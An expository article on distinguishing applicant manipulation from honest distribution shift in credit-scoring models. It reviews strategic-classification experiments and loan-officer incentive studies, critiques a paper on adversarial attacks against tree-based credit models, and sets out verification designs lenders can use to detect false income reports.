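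People who didn't see the formula mostly failed to manipulate it. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% for those who saw it. A lender that keeps its scorecard secret therefore has some protection, but could lose it suddenly if applicants work out the rule.

For income alone, the strategy-robust rule did better by $0.19 when disclosed, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). Phone use explained under 3% of the variation in income, so even a good rule could reduce the error by only about 1% compared with paying everyone the same. The disclosed ordinary rule's error was 3% higher than in control weeks, so it probably did worse than paying everyone the same.

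The average result may overstate the benefit for a typical prediction task. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in their online appendix that they favoured characteristics for which the two methods produced clearly different rules, a criterion they added after registering their plan. They acknowledge that these characteristics may be unusually sensitive to manipulation. Some, such as the number of texts sent in the first week, were also measures of phone use. But the advantage didn't depend on having studied the same people before. Among participants whom the researchers had never paid for the relevant behaviours individually, the errors after disclosure were $4.68 and $4.11.

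The cost model ranked the two rules correctly but greatly overestimated the error of the disclosed ordinary rule, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the strategy-robust rule was close ($4.02 against $4.13). A lender could use such a model to avoid scorecards that are vulnerable to manipulation, but shouldn't rely on its estimates of how large their losses would be.

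### Could a lender use this method?

An alternative to the strategy-robust rule is to keep retraining an ordinary model as applicants learn to exploit it. In simulations based on the estimated costs, retraining performed nearly as well as the strategy-robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. For predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than no retraining. Dropping the most manipulable features also discarded some useful information.

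A lender would find the costs of manipulation harder to estimate, since most applicants apply only once. Björkegren and colleagues imitated this by keeping only one rewarded week for each participant. The cost estimates hardly changed when averaged over many random selections of weeks, but a lender would have only one selection, so its estimates would be much noisier. The researchers also asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond. The correlation between the guessed and measured costs was only 0.30. In simulation, an income rule based on the guesses still recovered most of the benefit, but a rule for intelligence didn't improve.

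The experiment provides strong evidence that people change their behaviour to suit a scoring rule. It observed no loans or defaults, so it provides no evidence about how much such changes would reduce a credit model's AUC or bias its PDs. Repayment might also respond to the loan itself, whereas a participant's income at the start of the study was already fixed. A cash payment is also a stronger reward than a loan of the same size, because the borrower has to repay the loan.

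The costs are also specific to phone behaviour. Sending 29 texts takes time and money, while writing a false income takes neither, so the main deterrent to lying about income is the risk of getting caught. A lender would have to measure how applicants respond to that risk, perhaps by varying how often it checks incomes. The study did not test whether costs stay the same in a recession, when people may need money more urgently and have more time to manipulate.

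### A bank that changed its officers' pay

*Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013) studies an experiment with real loans at a large American bank. In 2004, all small-business loan officers in the bank's New England division received fixed salaries. In 2005, the bank began to pay about half of them according to how much they lent. The data cover more than 30,000 applications and more than 130 officers.

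The bank didn't choose the officers at random. It changed the pay of those whose records were in one of its older personnel systems, and officers couldn't switch systems. This was unrelated to their performance, and the two groups had made similar decisions in 2004. Agarwal and Ben-David compared the change in each group over time, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among officers on volume pay) − (change among officers on salary)

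For example, if defaults rose from 4.0% to 5.5% in the first group and from 4.0% to 4.3% in the second, the effect would be 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 percentage points. An economic change that affected both groups equally would cancel out.

Volume pay increased lending by 31% and average loan size by 15%. The chance of default within 12 months rose by 1.2 percentage points, or 28%. The published version, *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018), puts the increase at 24%. It also reports that an estimated version of the bank's default model lost its predictive power.

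Most of these results aren't evidence of false inputs. The bank was paying officers to lend more, and larger loans are harder to repay. The 2013 analysis attributes about 40% of the increase in defaults to loans that officers on salary wouldn't have made, and about 66% to those loans and excessively large ones combined. Some officers may have inflated an applicant's rating to justify such a loan, but others may have accepted more risk.

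The best evidence of altered information comes from the bank's internal risk rating, which officers calculated from documents and an interview and could adjust if they thought an applicant deserved better. Under volume pay, the average rating of approved loans improved by about 30% of a standard deviation while defaults rose, and the officers' assessments added no information about who would default. If officers had knowingly lent to riskier firms and rated them honestly, the ratings should have got worse.

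However, credit ratings from an outside agency, which officers didn't set, also improved, by about 10% of a standard deviation, so officers may have selected applicants who looked good on paper. In the 2018 version, the observable characteristics of approved loans didn't change, and Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers overlooked unfavourable soft information, the kind that securitisation had discouraged lenders from collecting. An officer who hears that a firm is losing its main customer and still gives it a good rating has altered an input, while one who never asks has only left the model without useful information. Evaluators can't distinguish the two using final ratings and defaults, but they might be able to with earlier versions of each rating, like those the European bank kept.

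A bank could also choose to ignore soft information, even without any deception. In the theory in *Loan Prospecting* (Heider and Inderst, 2012), competition makes finding new borrowers more important and worsens the conflict between banks and their officers. Banks may then decide to approve loans on hard information alone.

The applicants may also have changed. Officers on volume pay attracted new applicants, who could have been riskier in ways that the records didn't show. The Kenyan experiment didn't have this problem because it tested its rules on people who had already joined. Randomly assigning pay would separate the effect of pay from that of the economy, but it wouldn't separate the effect of false ratings from that of a new group of customers.

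### Ranking agents without an experiment

Few lenders will change their loan officers' pay just to detect manipulation. Chang and colleagues' method, developed for health insurers, instead compares agents who already differ in their willingness to exaggerate. It estimates what each insurer would have reported for the same members.

In the earlier example, the more honest insurer looked worse because its members were sicker. Each insurer exaggerates its rate by 1/(2λ), where λ measures its reluctance to exaggerate. If both had the same members, with a true rate of 5%, the insurer with a λ of 10 would report 10% and the one with a λ of 30 would report 6.7%, so the more honest insurer would correctly look better.

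To estimate these rates, an analyst trains a model that uses a member's characteristics and insurer to predict whether the member's record will include a diagnosis. The analyst then changes the insurer, keeps the characteristics the same and compares the average predictions. Repeating this for every pair of insurers produces a ranking.

The ranking is correct only under several assumptions:

- All insurers face the same payment formula and the same underlying cost of exaggerating, apart from their own λ. The payment rises with the reported rate, but not at an increasing pace, and each further exaggeration costs more than the last.
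- The recorded characteristics are true and include everything that affects both a member's choice of insurer and the diagnosis.
- Members with any given characteristics could have joined any of the insurers.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true order. It ranked the worst offenders higher than anomaly detection did, and found them with fewer audits than selecting at random or by payment size. They also applied it to claims from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. Nobody knows the true order there, but the ranking was related to the share of for-profit healthcare providers, a suspected cause of exaggeration. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, since for-profit providers may also treat different patients.

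For a lender, the agents would be brokers or loan officers, and the reported diagnosis could be replaced by a reported high income. Differences in brokers' commissions wouldn't necessarily break the first assumption. Paying one broker k times as much as another for the same report is mathematically equivalent to dividing the higher-paid broker's λ by k. The ranking would then reflect both how dishonest brokers are and how much they stand to earn, which is acceptable for deciding whose applications to check but unfair as a basis for punishment.

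The assumption about characteristics is harder to meet. The lender would have to predict income from facts that the broker can't alter, such as bureau records, and these may miss important differences between clients. A broker who specialises in well-paid contractors would look dishonest if the records didn't include type of employment. Brokers who work in different towns may also have few comparable clients. The officers in New England would pose the same difficulty, because many branches had only one officer. The method is better suited to a central office where any officer might handle any application, especially if a computer assigns the applications at random.

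In that setting, the ranking could help a lender decide where to look for false incomes. All the officers would work in the same economy, so a recession alone wouldn't make one look worse than another. But if every officer inflated incomes by the same amount, the method would find no difference between them, and the lender would still need to check some incomes against independent records.

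## A study that combined economic stress with attacks

In December 2025 Baviskar tested whether attacks on credit models do more damage during economic stress, a pattern called conditional adversarial fragility in the paper. Baviskar used Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 and measured stress with the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to move. The calm group has 166,027 loans from times when the VIX was below 15, and the stress group has 100,976 loans from times when it was above 20. Baviskar left out the loans in between.

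Each group had its own LightGBM model, which combines many decision trees, and both models used the same settings. Each model scored 2,000 loans from its own group before and after an iterated gradient attack with ε = 0.1 and ten steps. In the calm group, the AUC fell from 1.0000 to 0.9554, a drop of 0.0446. In the stress group, it fell from 1.0000 to 0.9123, a drop of 0.0877. The second drop is 1.97 times the first, and Baviskar concludes that stress nearly doubles a model's vulnerability.

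### Other measures give other ratios

Baviskar also reports how the attack changed accuracy, expected loss and the share of defaulters that the models missed at three cut-offs.

| Measure | Change in calm | Change in stress | Stress ÷ calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | −0.0446 | −0.0877 | 1.97 |
| Accuracy | −40.5 points | −38.2 points | 0.94 |
| Expected loss per loan | +$334 | +$320 | 0.96 |
| Missed defaulters, "balanced" cut-off | +1.4 points | +4.1 points | 2.93 |
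| Missed defaulters, "conservative" cut-off | +4.3 points | +4.1 points | 0.95 |
| Missed defaulters, "high-risk" cut-off | +4.3 points | +4.7 points | 1.09 |

The attack did clearly more damage in stress on two of the six measures. On three others it did slightly more in calm.

The largest ratio, 2.93, depends on very few people. The test sets contained 348 defaulters in calm and 364 in stress. At the balanced cut-off, the number of missed defaulters rose from 3 to 8 in calm and from 6 to 21 in stress. Baviskar describes the cut-offs as percentiles of predicted risk, which can't be right. If 17.4% of borrowers default, a lender that flagged only the riskiest 10% of loans would miss at least 43% of defaulters, but the reported miss rate at that cut-off before the attack is 2.9%. The cut-offs are probably fixed PDs of 50%, 90% and 95%.

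Most of the lost accuracy came from good borrowers. At the balanced cut-off, the models flagged 49.9% of them after the attack in calm conditions and 44.3% under stress. Expected loss tripled because the attack raised good borrowers' PDs, as in Baviskar's other attack experiment. The AUC fell much less because most defaulters still had higher scores than the good borrowers whose PDs had risen.

### A perfect score before the attack

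The clean AUC of 1.0000 is the most serious problem. The calm test set has 348 defaulters and 1,652 other borrowers, which makes 574,896 pairs, and the model must have ranked fewer than 29 of them wrongly. People often default because they fall ill or lose a job long after they apply, so nobody could predict default this well from an application. The features probably included information Lending Club recorded after making the loan.

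Its public files contain many columns of this kind. In *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment*, Namvar, Siami and colleagues (2018) list total payments, recoveries, and the date and amount of the last payment among them. They note that few studies of these data have dealt with the problem. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) reports AUCs of about 0.69 to 0.705 on Lending Club loans using information available at application. Adding total payments made accuracies in the high 90s possible. Baviskar's two models had accuracies of 99.85% and 99.70%.

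In *PaMIR*, a benchmark of public credit datasets, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on loans from the online lender Bondora. A model had an AUC of 0.768 with 46 features known at application and 1.000 with 30 columns recorded later. None of the later columns had an AUC above 0.95 by itself, so a developer who looked only for a single suspicious column would have missed the leak.

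Baviskar attributes the perfect score to features that separate the two classes well and treats it as a noise-free baseline for measuring the attack. The paper doesn't list the features. If they include total payments, the attack partly simulates an applicant who falsifies the repayment record of a loan they haven't received yet. A lender's model can't use that record and has to rely on features such as income, so an attack could affect it very differently. In the companion paper, *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, the neural network's AUC fell by about 0.17 under an attack with the same nominal budget, though on different data.

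Perfect AUCs can also hide a difference between the groups, because both groups may be easy to predict without being equally easy. Baviskar, however, argues that equal clean AUCs rule out the possibility that loans in the stress group were harder to predict. At the strictest cut-off, the stress model missed 7.4% of defaulters (27 people) before the attack, compared with 4.3% (15 people) for the calm model. This difference could be chance, but the stress model may have had less room for error from the start.

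### How stressful was the stress period?

The default rate was 17.4% in the calm group and 18.2% in the stress group. Lending Club's default rate often changes by more than this from year to year. *The Challenger* (2025), a paper on when new data justify a new model, reports rates of 16.9% for loans from 2013 and 19.4% for loans from 2014. That rise is about three times the gap between Baviskar's groups. US unemployment fell during 2014 and 2015, whereas it rises sharply in the recessions used in supervisors' stress tests.

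The VIX reflects the mood of stock market investors around the time of the loan. Lending Club's borrowers repay over three or five years, so the index is a poor measure of the conditions they faced. The biggest jump in the VIX in those two years came in August 2015, so the stress group may also contain a larger share of loans made late in the period. If it does, any other change in Lending Club's business during 2015 would look like an effect of stress.

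### One period, one model

Baviskar's calm and stress models had the same settings but were trained on different loans, about 133,000 for the calm model and about 81,000 for the stress model. The experiment therefore didn't hold the model constant, although Baviskar describes it as doing so. Two models trained on different loans will divide borrowers at different points, even if the economy hasn't changed, and one may be easier to attack. The difference between the two drops in AUC combines the effect of the period with the effect of the model.

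Researchers could estimate the second effect by training ten models on random samples of 81,000 calm loans and attacking each one. If the drops ranged from 0.03 to 0.09, the ratio of 1.97 would be unremarkable. Baviskar writes that the pattern was consistent across several runs but gives no figures for those runs.

### Gradients of a step function

A model built from decision trees is a step function, meaning that its prediction stays the same over a range of values and then jumps. Baviskar estimated the gradient by raising each feature by 0.0001:

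slope = [f(x + 0.0001) − f(x)] / 0.0001

Suppose a model lowers the PD from 12% to 8% when a rescaled income passes 0.50, and a borrower has an income of 0.45. Raising it to 0.4501 doesn't change the PD, so the estimated slope is zero and the attack doesn't change income. But an increase of 0.05, half the budget, would have cut the PD by a third. If a feature has 200 jumps spread evenly over a range of 4, only 0.5% of borrowers are close enough to a jump for a step of 0.0001 to cross it.

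*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) treats existing gradient methods as inapplicable to tree ensembles. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tried an attack based on gradient estimates against a tree model that detects phishing. The model's robustness score was 0.981, almost the same as its accuracy without an attack. Using four times as many queries or ten times as much refinement did not help the attacker. A different method that used only the model's yes-or-no decisions cut the score to 0.653.

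Baviskar's attack changed some features, since accuracy fell by about 40 points. But which features it changed depended on where each model's jumps were, and the direction of the changes may have been close to random. The paper also doesn't explain how the features were scaled, and if income was in dollars, a budget of 0.1 allowed it to change by at most ten cents.

Baviskar suggests treating the ratio of 1.97 as a lower bound because stronger attacks exist. But a stronger attack would increase both drops in AUC, so the ratio could rise or fall. For example, if the attack lowered the AUC by 0.15 in both groups, the ratio would be 1.

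### Could sampling noise explain the gap?

An AUC measured on 2,000 loans would be slightly different on another 2,000. Cho, Matthews and Harel (2018), in *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, compare several ways to estimate this uncertainty. The Hanley–McNeil method needs only the AUC, written A here, and the numbers of defaulters (D) and non-defaulters (N). If no two borrowers have the same score,

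variance = [A(1 − A) + (D − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / [(D − 1)(N − 1)]

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ is the chance that two random defaulters both have higher scores than one random non-defaulter. Q₂ is the chance that one random defaulter has a higher score than two random non-defaulters. Both formulas assume that the scores follow exponential distributions. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

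For the attacked calm loans, A is 0.9554, D is 348 and N is 1,652, which gives a standard error of 0.0078. For the attacked stress loans, A is 0.9123, D is 364 and N is 1,636, which gives a standard error of 0.0105. The clean AUCs are so close to 1 that they add almost no uncertainty. The drops in AUC differ by 0.0877 − 0.0446 = 0.0431, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.0078² + 0.0105²) = 0.0131.

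The gap is therefore 3.3 standard errors, and chance in the choice of test loans would produce a gap that large only about once in 1,000 times. The same calculation gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 3.0 for the ratio. DeLong's method, which Cho and colleagues also describe, does not need the assumption about the scores, but it requires each borrower's score.

This rules out only one kind of chance, because the formula takes the two trained models as given and doesn't account for randomness in training or the choice of 2014 and 2015. The two models almost certainly responded differently to this attack, but the experiment can't show whether stress caused the difference.

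### The case for the study

Baviskar acknowledges that the experiment used one kind of attack, one dataset and one measure of stress, and that it doesn't identify a cause. Baviskar presents the result as evidence of the effect and its direction, but doesn't claim that the effect would be the same size elsewhere.

The best argument for the study is that its question matters and the effect is plausible. If a downturn pushes more applicants close to a lender's cut-off, small false statements will change more decisions. A model might also give more weight in a downturn to features that applicants can misstate, such as the debt-to-income ratio. Baviskar proposes both mechanisms, and neither depends on leaked data, so a flawed experiment doesn't refute them.

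The first mechanism doesn't fit these models, though. Their Brier scores before the attack were 0.0013 and 0.0023, so nearly every PD was close to 0% or 100% and few borrowers were near a cut-off of 50%. Crowding around a cut-off also changes decisions more than rankings, and the headline ratio is about rankings.

As further evidence, Baviskar compares explanations of each loan's prediction before and after the attack, using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features behind it. An index of agreement between the two explanations was 0.90 in calm conditions and 0.68 under stress. One-third of the index is a language model's rating, but the other two-thirds show the same pattern. This result comes from the same two models, so it has the same weakness. Baviskar also suggests that explanations deteriorate before performance does and could give early warning. The study can't test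 this because it used only one attack, and a test would need a series of attacks of increasing size.

### Four cells and one frozen model

A better experiment would train one model on earlier loans, freeze it, and test it on loans from an ordinary period and a stressful one. Researchers would score each set of loans twice, with the inputs as recorded and with manipulated inputs. Here are some invented AUCs:

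| | Inputs as recorded | Manipulated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary period | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Stressful period | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The results give three effects:

- **Shift effect:** 0.69 − 0.72 = −0.03
- **Manipulation effect:** 0.67 − 0.72 = −0.05
- **Interaction:** (0.61 − 0.69) − (0.67 − 0.72) = −0.03

If the two effects added up, the AUC with both would be 0.72 − 0.03 − 0.05 = 0.64. It is 0.61, so manipulation lowers the AUC by an extra 0.03 in the stressful period. Baviskar wanted to measure this interaction. It can't come from a difference between models, because all four cells use the same model. The shift effect still covers everything that changed between the periods, including any rise in false statements already present in the recorded inputs.

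To find out whether a model retrained in a downturn is easier to attack, a lender could train a second model on loans from the stressful period and test both models in all four cells, using loans that neither has seen. This would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the period.

An interaction is harder to measure than a single AUC because it is calculated from four AUCs, each with its own error. With 2,000 loans per period, 18% of them defaults, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives the interaction a standard error of about 0.033 if the four errors are independent, so an interaction of −0.03 could easily be chance. With 20,000 loans per period, the standard error would be about 0.011. Baviskar's data would have allowed a test of that size, since a fifth of the stress group is about 20,000 loans.

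The errors aren't independent, because the same borrowers appear in both columns. If the clean and manipulated AUCs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error with 2,000 loans falls to about 0.015. Researchers can account for this correlation by resampling borrowers many times and recalculating all four AUCs each time.

### Differences and ratios

The same invented results also give different ratios on different scales. The AUC falls by 0.08 in the stressful period and 0.05 in the ordinary one, a ratio of 1.6. As percentages of the AUC before manipulation, the falls are 11.6% and 6.9%, a ratio of 1.67. The Gini coefficient falls by 42% and 23%, a ratio of 1.85. Researchers could therefore make the effect look larger by choosing a different scale.

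Ratios are also unreliable when the denominator is close to zero. If manipulation lowers the AUC by 0.002 in the ordinary period and 0.006 in the stressful one, the ratio is 3, but the interaction is only −0.004, far too small to measure with a few thousand loans. Differences can also mislead, because a loss of 0.05 doesn't mean the same thing at an AUC of 0.95 as at 0.65. Publishing all four AUCs lets readers make either comparison.

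The same four cells should also record calibration, since the AUC can miss overstatement that is common to all applicants.

### What else the design needs

For each manipulated application, researchers should make another copy with random noise of equal size, moving the same features equally far but in random directions. If the noise also produces an interaction of −0.03, the model is more sensitive to any error in the stressful period, not specifically to deliberate manipulation. Niewzwaag and colleagues found that noise did about as much harm as their gradient attacks, but the two weren't equal in size.

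The study should cover several periods, because with only two, any difference between them could explain the interaction. Rahman and Tabassum tested an unchanged model on nine years of loans. Adding a manipulated copy of each year's loans to that test would give nine manipulation effects to compare with unemployment. The variation among ordinary years would show how large an interaction can be without economic stress. The data should also include a real downturn. *The Challenger* left out loans from 2018 to 2020 because default rates were so unstable, but this experiment needs unstable years, provided that the loans have had time to mature.

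The manipulation should change only features that an applicant can misstate, recalculate any ratios that depend on them, and apply to borrowers whether or not they later default. If stated income is the only manipulable feature, a computer can try every permitted income and keep the one that gives the lowest probability of default (PD). This search doesn't require a gradient, so it works on tree models.

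Liashkov and colleagues check every column for leaked outcomes by asking whether the lender could have known its value when scoring the application. They also look for less obvious leaks. In a set of American small-business loans, for example, the recorded term revealed the outcome because loans that ran their full course had terms in whole years. Only 3.6% of loans with a term divisible by 12 months defaulted, compared with 87.7% of the rest.

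Shoeibi and colleagues fixed their thresholds and rules for interpreting the results before running their main tests. Doing the same would be useful here, because Baviskar's measures gave ratios from 0.94 to 2.93, and a researcher who chose among them afterwards could support almost any conclusion.

### Related work in 2026

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the 1.97 ratio. The closest studies each cover part of the design. Niewzwaag and colleagues ran attacks but didn't compare periods. Liashkov and colleagues removed leaked columns from 19 datasets but also shuffled the loans, so their benchmark can't be used to compare periods.

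Shoeibi and colleagues have come closest to filling the first column of the four-cell table, by testing 2013 models on loans from 2013 and 2016. Their code is public, and one of those models could serve as the frozen model with slight changes. Scoring both sets of loans again with overstated incomes would complete the table. The results still wouldn't apply to a recession, because there wasn't one in 2016.

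## Designs that separate the causes in a live portfolio

A lender whose model has got worse usually can't tell from its applications and repayment records whether the cause is false information or an honest change. To find out, it can check a random sample of applications, compare stated figures with independently recorded ones, look at when the change began, or introduce checks in some branches before others. This table shows the expected result of each test when only one cause is present.

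| Cause | Random checks of stated income | Stated income against verified data | Timing | Checks in randomly chosen branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Only record errors | Both move together | Follows a change in who applies, such as a new advertising campaign | Stated incomes don't respond |
| Default-rate shift | Only record errors | Both move slightly, and together | Follows the economy | Stated incomes don't respond |
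| Relationship shift | Only record errors | Neither moves, or both move together | Follows the economy or a change in an unrecorded cause of default | Stated incomes don't respond |
| Input manipulation | Many false reports | Stated income moves and verified data don't | Follows a new rule or incentive | Stated incomes fall where checks begin |

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives some support for inferring causes from patterns in the data. It sorts drift by origin, simulates each kind, and finds that different origins produce different patterns. For example, a change in a hidden common cause can alter the association between a feature and the outcome while the feature's real effect stays the same, roughly as with the honest contractors in the income example. The paper has no category for false reports, so a lender needs tests designed to find them.

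### Checking a random sample

A verification sample is a random set of applications whose stated inputs the lender checks against independent records. In case (a) of the income example, 62.5% of applicants report a high income, and a fifth of those reports are false. If the lender picks 100 of the high-income reports at random and checks them against tax records, it should find about 20 false ones. The standard deviation of this count is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so the count will usually be between 12 and 28.

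If the new high earners are honest, their reports will fail a check only because of errors in the records. Suppose this happens to 3% of honest reports. The chance of 12 or more failures in 100 checks would then be under 1 in 10,000. With a hundred checks, the lender can therefore separate two explanations that it couldn't separate with any number of loan outcomes.

Record errors also add to the count when some applicants are lying. If e is the share of honest reports that fail a check, and every false report fails, then

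share of reports that are false = (share that fail − e) / (1 − e)

In case (a), 20 false reports and about 2.4 honest ones would fail, and the formula gives (0.224 − 0.03) / 0.97 = 20%.

An honest income report may not match the documents used to check it. A contractor who earns $70,000 a year may have a month without pay, and a bank statement from that month would make an honest report look false. A full year of tax records avoids the problem if the contractor's income hasn't changed since. Some applicants also won't supply documents. If 85 of 100 respond and 17 of their reports are false, the number of false reports among all 100 could be anywhere from 17 to 32.

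The lender also needs to know how common false reports were in the training period, which it can estimate by checking applications from that time. If a fifth of high incomes had always been false, the model would have learned a default rate of 5.6% for that group from the start, and false reports couldn't explain why its performance fell. Samples of 100 applications from each period are enough to show a rise from 3% to 20%, but the lender would need about 900 from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 20%.

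Random selection matters more than sample size. A lender that checked only its 100 most suspicious applications and found 60 false ones would have learned little about the applications it didn't check. It could use Chang and colleagues' ranking method to direct extra checks to particular brokers, and Singh and colleagues' SHIFT method to help choose which feature to check first.

Even an accurate count of false reports doesn't establish that they caused the losses. The insolvent Canadians who misreported their incomes defaulted less often than other debtors, and some applicants who lie may still repay. To measure the damage, the lender has to track whether the applicants it checked repay their loans. With 1,000 checks of high reported incomes, it would find about 200 false reports and 800 true ones. If their default rates were 12% and 4%, the standard error of the 8-point difference would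 be about 2.4 points, so the difference would be clear once those loans had matured.

### Comparing stated and verified features

A lender may already hold verified data that measure much the same thing as a feature applicants can manipulate. Some applicants let lenders see their bank accounts, and the deposits give a rough idea of income. Stated incomes and deposits should both rise if applicants are earning more, but only stated incomes should rise if applicants have begun to overstate them.

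Suppose deposits place 90% of people in the correct income group. Before any change, half of applicants state a high income, and stated income disagrees with deposits for 10% of them. In case (a), the deposits of most of the liars contradict their stated incomes:

| | Before | (a) False reports | (b) Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stated income, low deposits | 5% | 16.25% | 6.25% |
| Low stated income, high deposits | 5% | 3.75% | 3.75% |
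| Total disagreement | 10% | 20% | 10% |

With 1,000 applications in each period, the standard error of the change in total disagreement would be about 1.6 points, so a rise of 10 points would be obvious. The lender wouldn't have to wait for defaults. Deposits wouldn't have to be an accurate measure of any one person's income, as long as they were equally accurate in both periods.

The formula from *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* can estimate misreporting from such data, because it works with any consequence of true income, not only default. The estimate is more precise when income affects the consequence more strongly. Income probably affects deposits more strongly than it affects default, and deposits appear within weeks.

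Suppose true high earners deposit an average of $5,000 a month and low earners $2,500, a gap of $2,500. If 20% of reported high incomes are false, people who report high incomes deposit an average of 0.8 × $5,000 + 0.2 × $2,500 = $4,500, and the gap shrinks to $2,000. The estimated false share is (2,500 − 2,000) / 2,500 = 20%.

Contractors could also create this gap without lying. If clients pay them into a business account that the lender can't see, their stated incomes will rise while their visible deposits stay low, as they would for applicants who lie. A new application form that asks for income before tax instead of after it would have a similar effect. A gap between stated and verified figures is therefore a good reason to check a random sample of incomes, but isn't sufficient evidence of lying.

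The lender can also make the opposite error, because applicants can manipulate verified features too. Someone who rents another person's credit history changes the bureau record, and an applicant can move borrowed money through an account to create deposits. When applicants can easily alter both stated and verified figures, a rise in both isn't enough to show that the change is real.

### Did the change follow a rule or the economy?

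People misreport their incomes in response to an incentive, so false reports should become more common after the incentive changes. When the European bank moved its cut-off, the extra scoring trials moved with it. A lender can look for the same pattern by recording the dates of its rule changes and plotting stated incomes before and after each one.

Suppose that in March a lender starts offering a lower interest rate to applicants who earn at least $50,000, and the share who report that much rises from 50% in February to 62.5% in April. Pay rises are an unlikely explanation, because few people can get one that quickly. The economy would also be an unlikely explanation if unemployment had been climbing since the previous autumn without affecting stated incomes. It helps to compare features that the new rule doesn't reward, because a general change in applicants would probably alter some of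 them too.

Improvements in applicants' data after a rule change can be real, even when they are sudden. Incomes rise slowly, but an applicant can pay off a credit card in a day. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh simulated applicants' responses using American credit score data. A lender that anticipated gaming caused more real improvement than one that ignored it, especially when few applicants qualified at the outset, but even the lender that ignored gaming caused some. A new rule can also change who applies. Offering cheaper loans to high earners should attract more of them, causing a covariate shift that coincides with the rule change.

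A recession creates the reverse problem. People who have lost their jobs have more reason to overstate their income, so false reports may rise with unemployment even though the lender's rules haven't changed. A lender that relied on timing alone would blame the economy and never check for false reports. Lenders also tend to tighten their rules when the economy gets worse, as the European bank did, and then the timing fits both explanations.

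Manipulation may begin well after the rule that rewards it takes effect, since applicants need time to learn what works. A slow rise in manipulation is also much harder to date than a sudden one. With 2,000 applications a month, the standard error of the share who report a high income is about 1.1 percentage points, so a rise of half a point a month would take several months to notice, and by then other things would have changed.

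The lender may also date the change wrongly if it relies on an automatic alarm. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that data can drift without triggering commonly used detectors. The PSI also misses changes within a band. If one band covers incomes from $50,000 to $75,000, applicants who earn $51,000 can all claim $74,000 without changing the PSI.

### Staggering checks across branches

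A lender can avoid the problem of coinciding dates by choosing the dates itself. Suppose it has 40 branches and randomly picks 20 to start checking incomes in January, while the rest start in July. For six months, both groups face the same economy. If applicants have been lying and checks make them stop, the share who report a high income should fall from 62.5% to 50% only in the first group. The lender could stagger a rule change in the same way. This applies the logic of the Kenyan phone experiment to ordinary lending.

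The number of branches limits the precision of the comparison. If each branch has 250 applicants in the period and the true share of high earners varies between branches with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is about 1.9 points. A fall of 12.5 points would be unmistakable, but a fall of 3 points could be chance. Comparing each branch with its own earlier figures would improve the precision, because much of the variation between branches is permanent.

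Checks can change more than what people write on the form. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, treat a check as a price on faking. In their model, the total cost of faking a feature is

cost of faking = effort + p × Δ

where p is the probability that the lender catches the fake and Δ is the difference to the applicant between being accepted and being caught. The applicant compares this with the cost of qualifying honestly and with the value of being accepted, and chooses whichever option leaves them best off.

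In their example, acceptance is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so Δ is 2. Faking an asset figure takes 0.2 in effort, faking an income takes 0.3, earning a real credential takes 0.6, and raising real income takes 0.8. If the lender catches 5% of fakes, the effort and expected loss from a false asset figure total 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. If it catches 40%, the total is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The applicant switches when the lender catches 20% of false asset figures and 15% of false incomes. If both honest routes took more than 1 in effort and the lender caught 40% of fakes, the applicant would not apply.

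A lender that introduces income checks can misjudge their effect if it ignores the applicants who give up. Suppose that 10,000 people would normally apply, and 1,250 of them are low earners who claim a high income. If the checks persuade all 1,250 to go elsewhere, 8,750 applicants remain, of whom 5,000 report a high income. The share reporting a high income falls from 62.5% to 57.1%. It would fall by the same amount if the 1,250 were contractors who reported their high incomes honestly but were put off by the paperwork, so the lender could conclude that it had stopped fraud when it had only driven away honest customers.

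The lender could tell from the number of applications that people had left, but not which people. It would help if the lender obtained the records itself, with the applicant's permission, so that honest people had no extra work. It could also select some applications for checking after people had applied, without warning, to measure false reports before anyone could react.

The penalty a lender chooses affects how much the lender learns. Applicants in the model respond only to p × Δ, so catching 20% of fakes with a Δ of 2 deters them as much as catching 4% with a Δ of 10. If the lender catches every fake it checks, the first policy yields five times as many verified incomes. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks and severe penalties, while a social planner prefers the opposite. Their evidence comes from theory and numerical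 experiments, so it doesn't establish how real borrowers respond.

### When both causes are at work

A lender may well face a recession and false incomes together. Suppose a quarter of low earners claim a high income, as in case (a), while a recession raises the default rate of true high earners from 4% to 6% and that of low earners from 12% to 18%. The default rate among people who report a high income depends on both:

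| | Everyone honest | A fifth of reported high incomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary period | 4% | 5.6% |
| Recession | 6% | 8.4% |

The model still predicts 4%, so it is 4.4 points too low. These are the same four cells as in the design for combining stress with attacks, but a live lender observes only the bottom right-hand one. It can work out the rest if it knows the share of false reports, f. If d_true is the default rate of true high earners and d_false is that of people who falsely claim a high income, then

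shortfall = (d_true − 4%) + f × (d_false − d_true)

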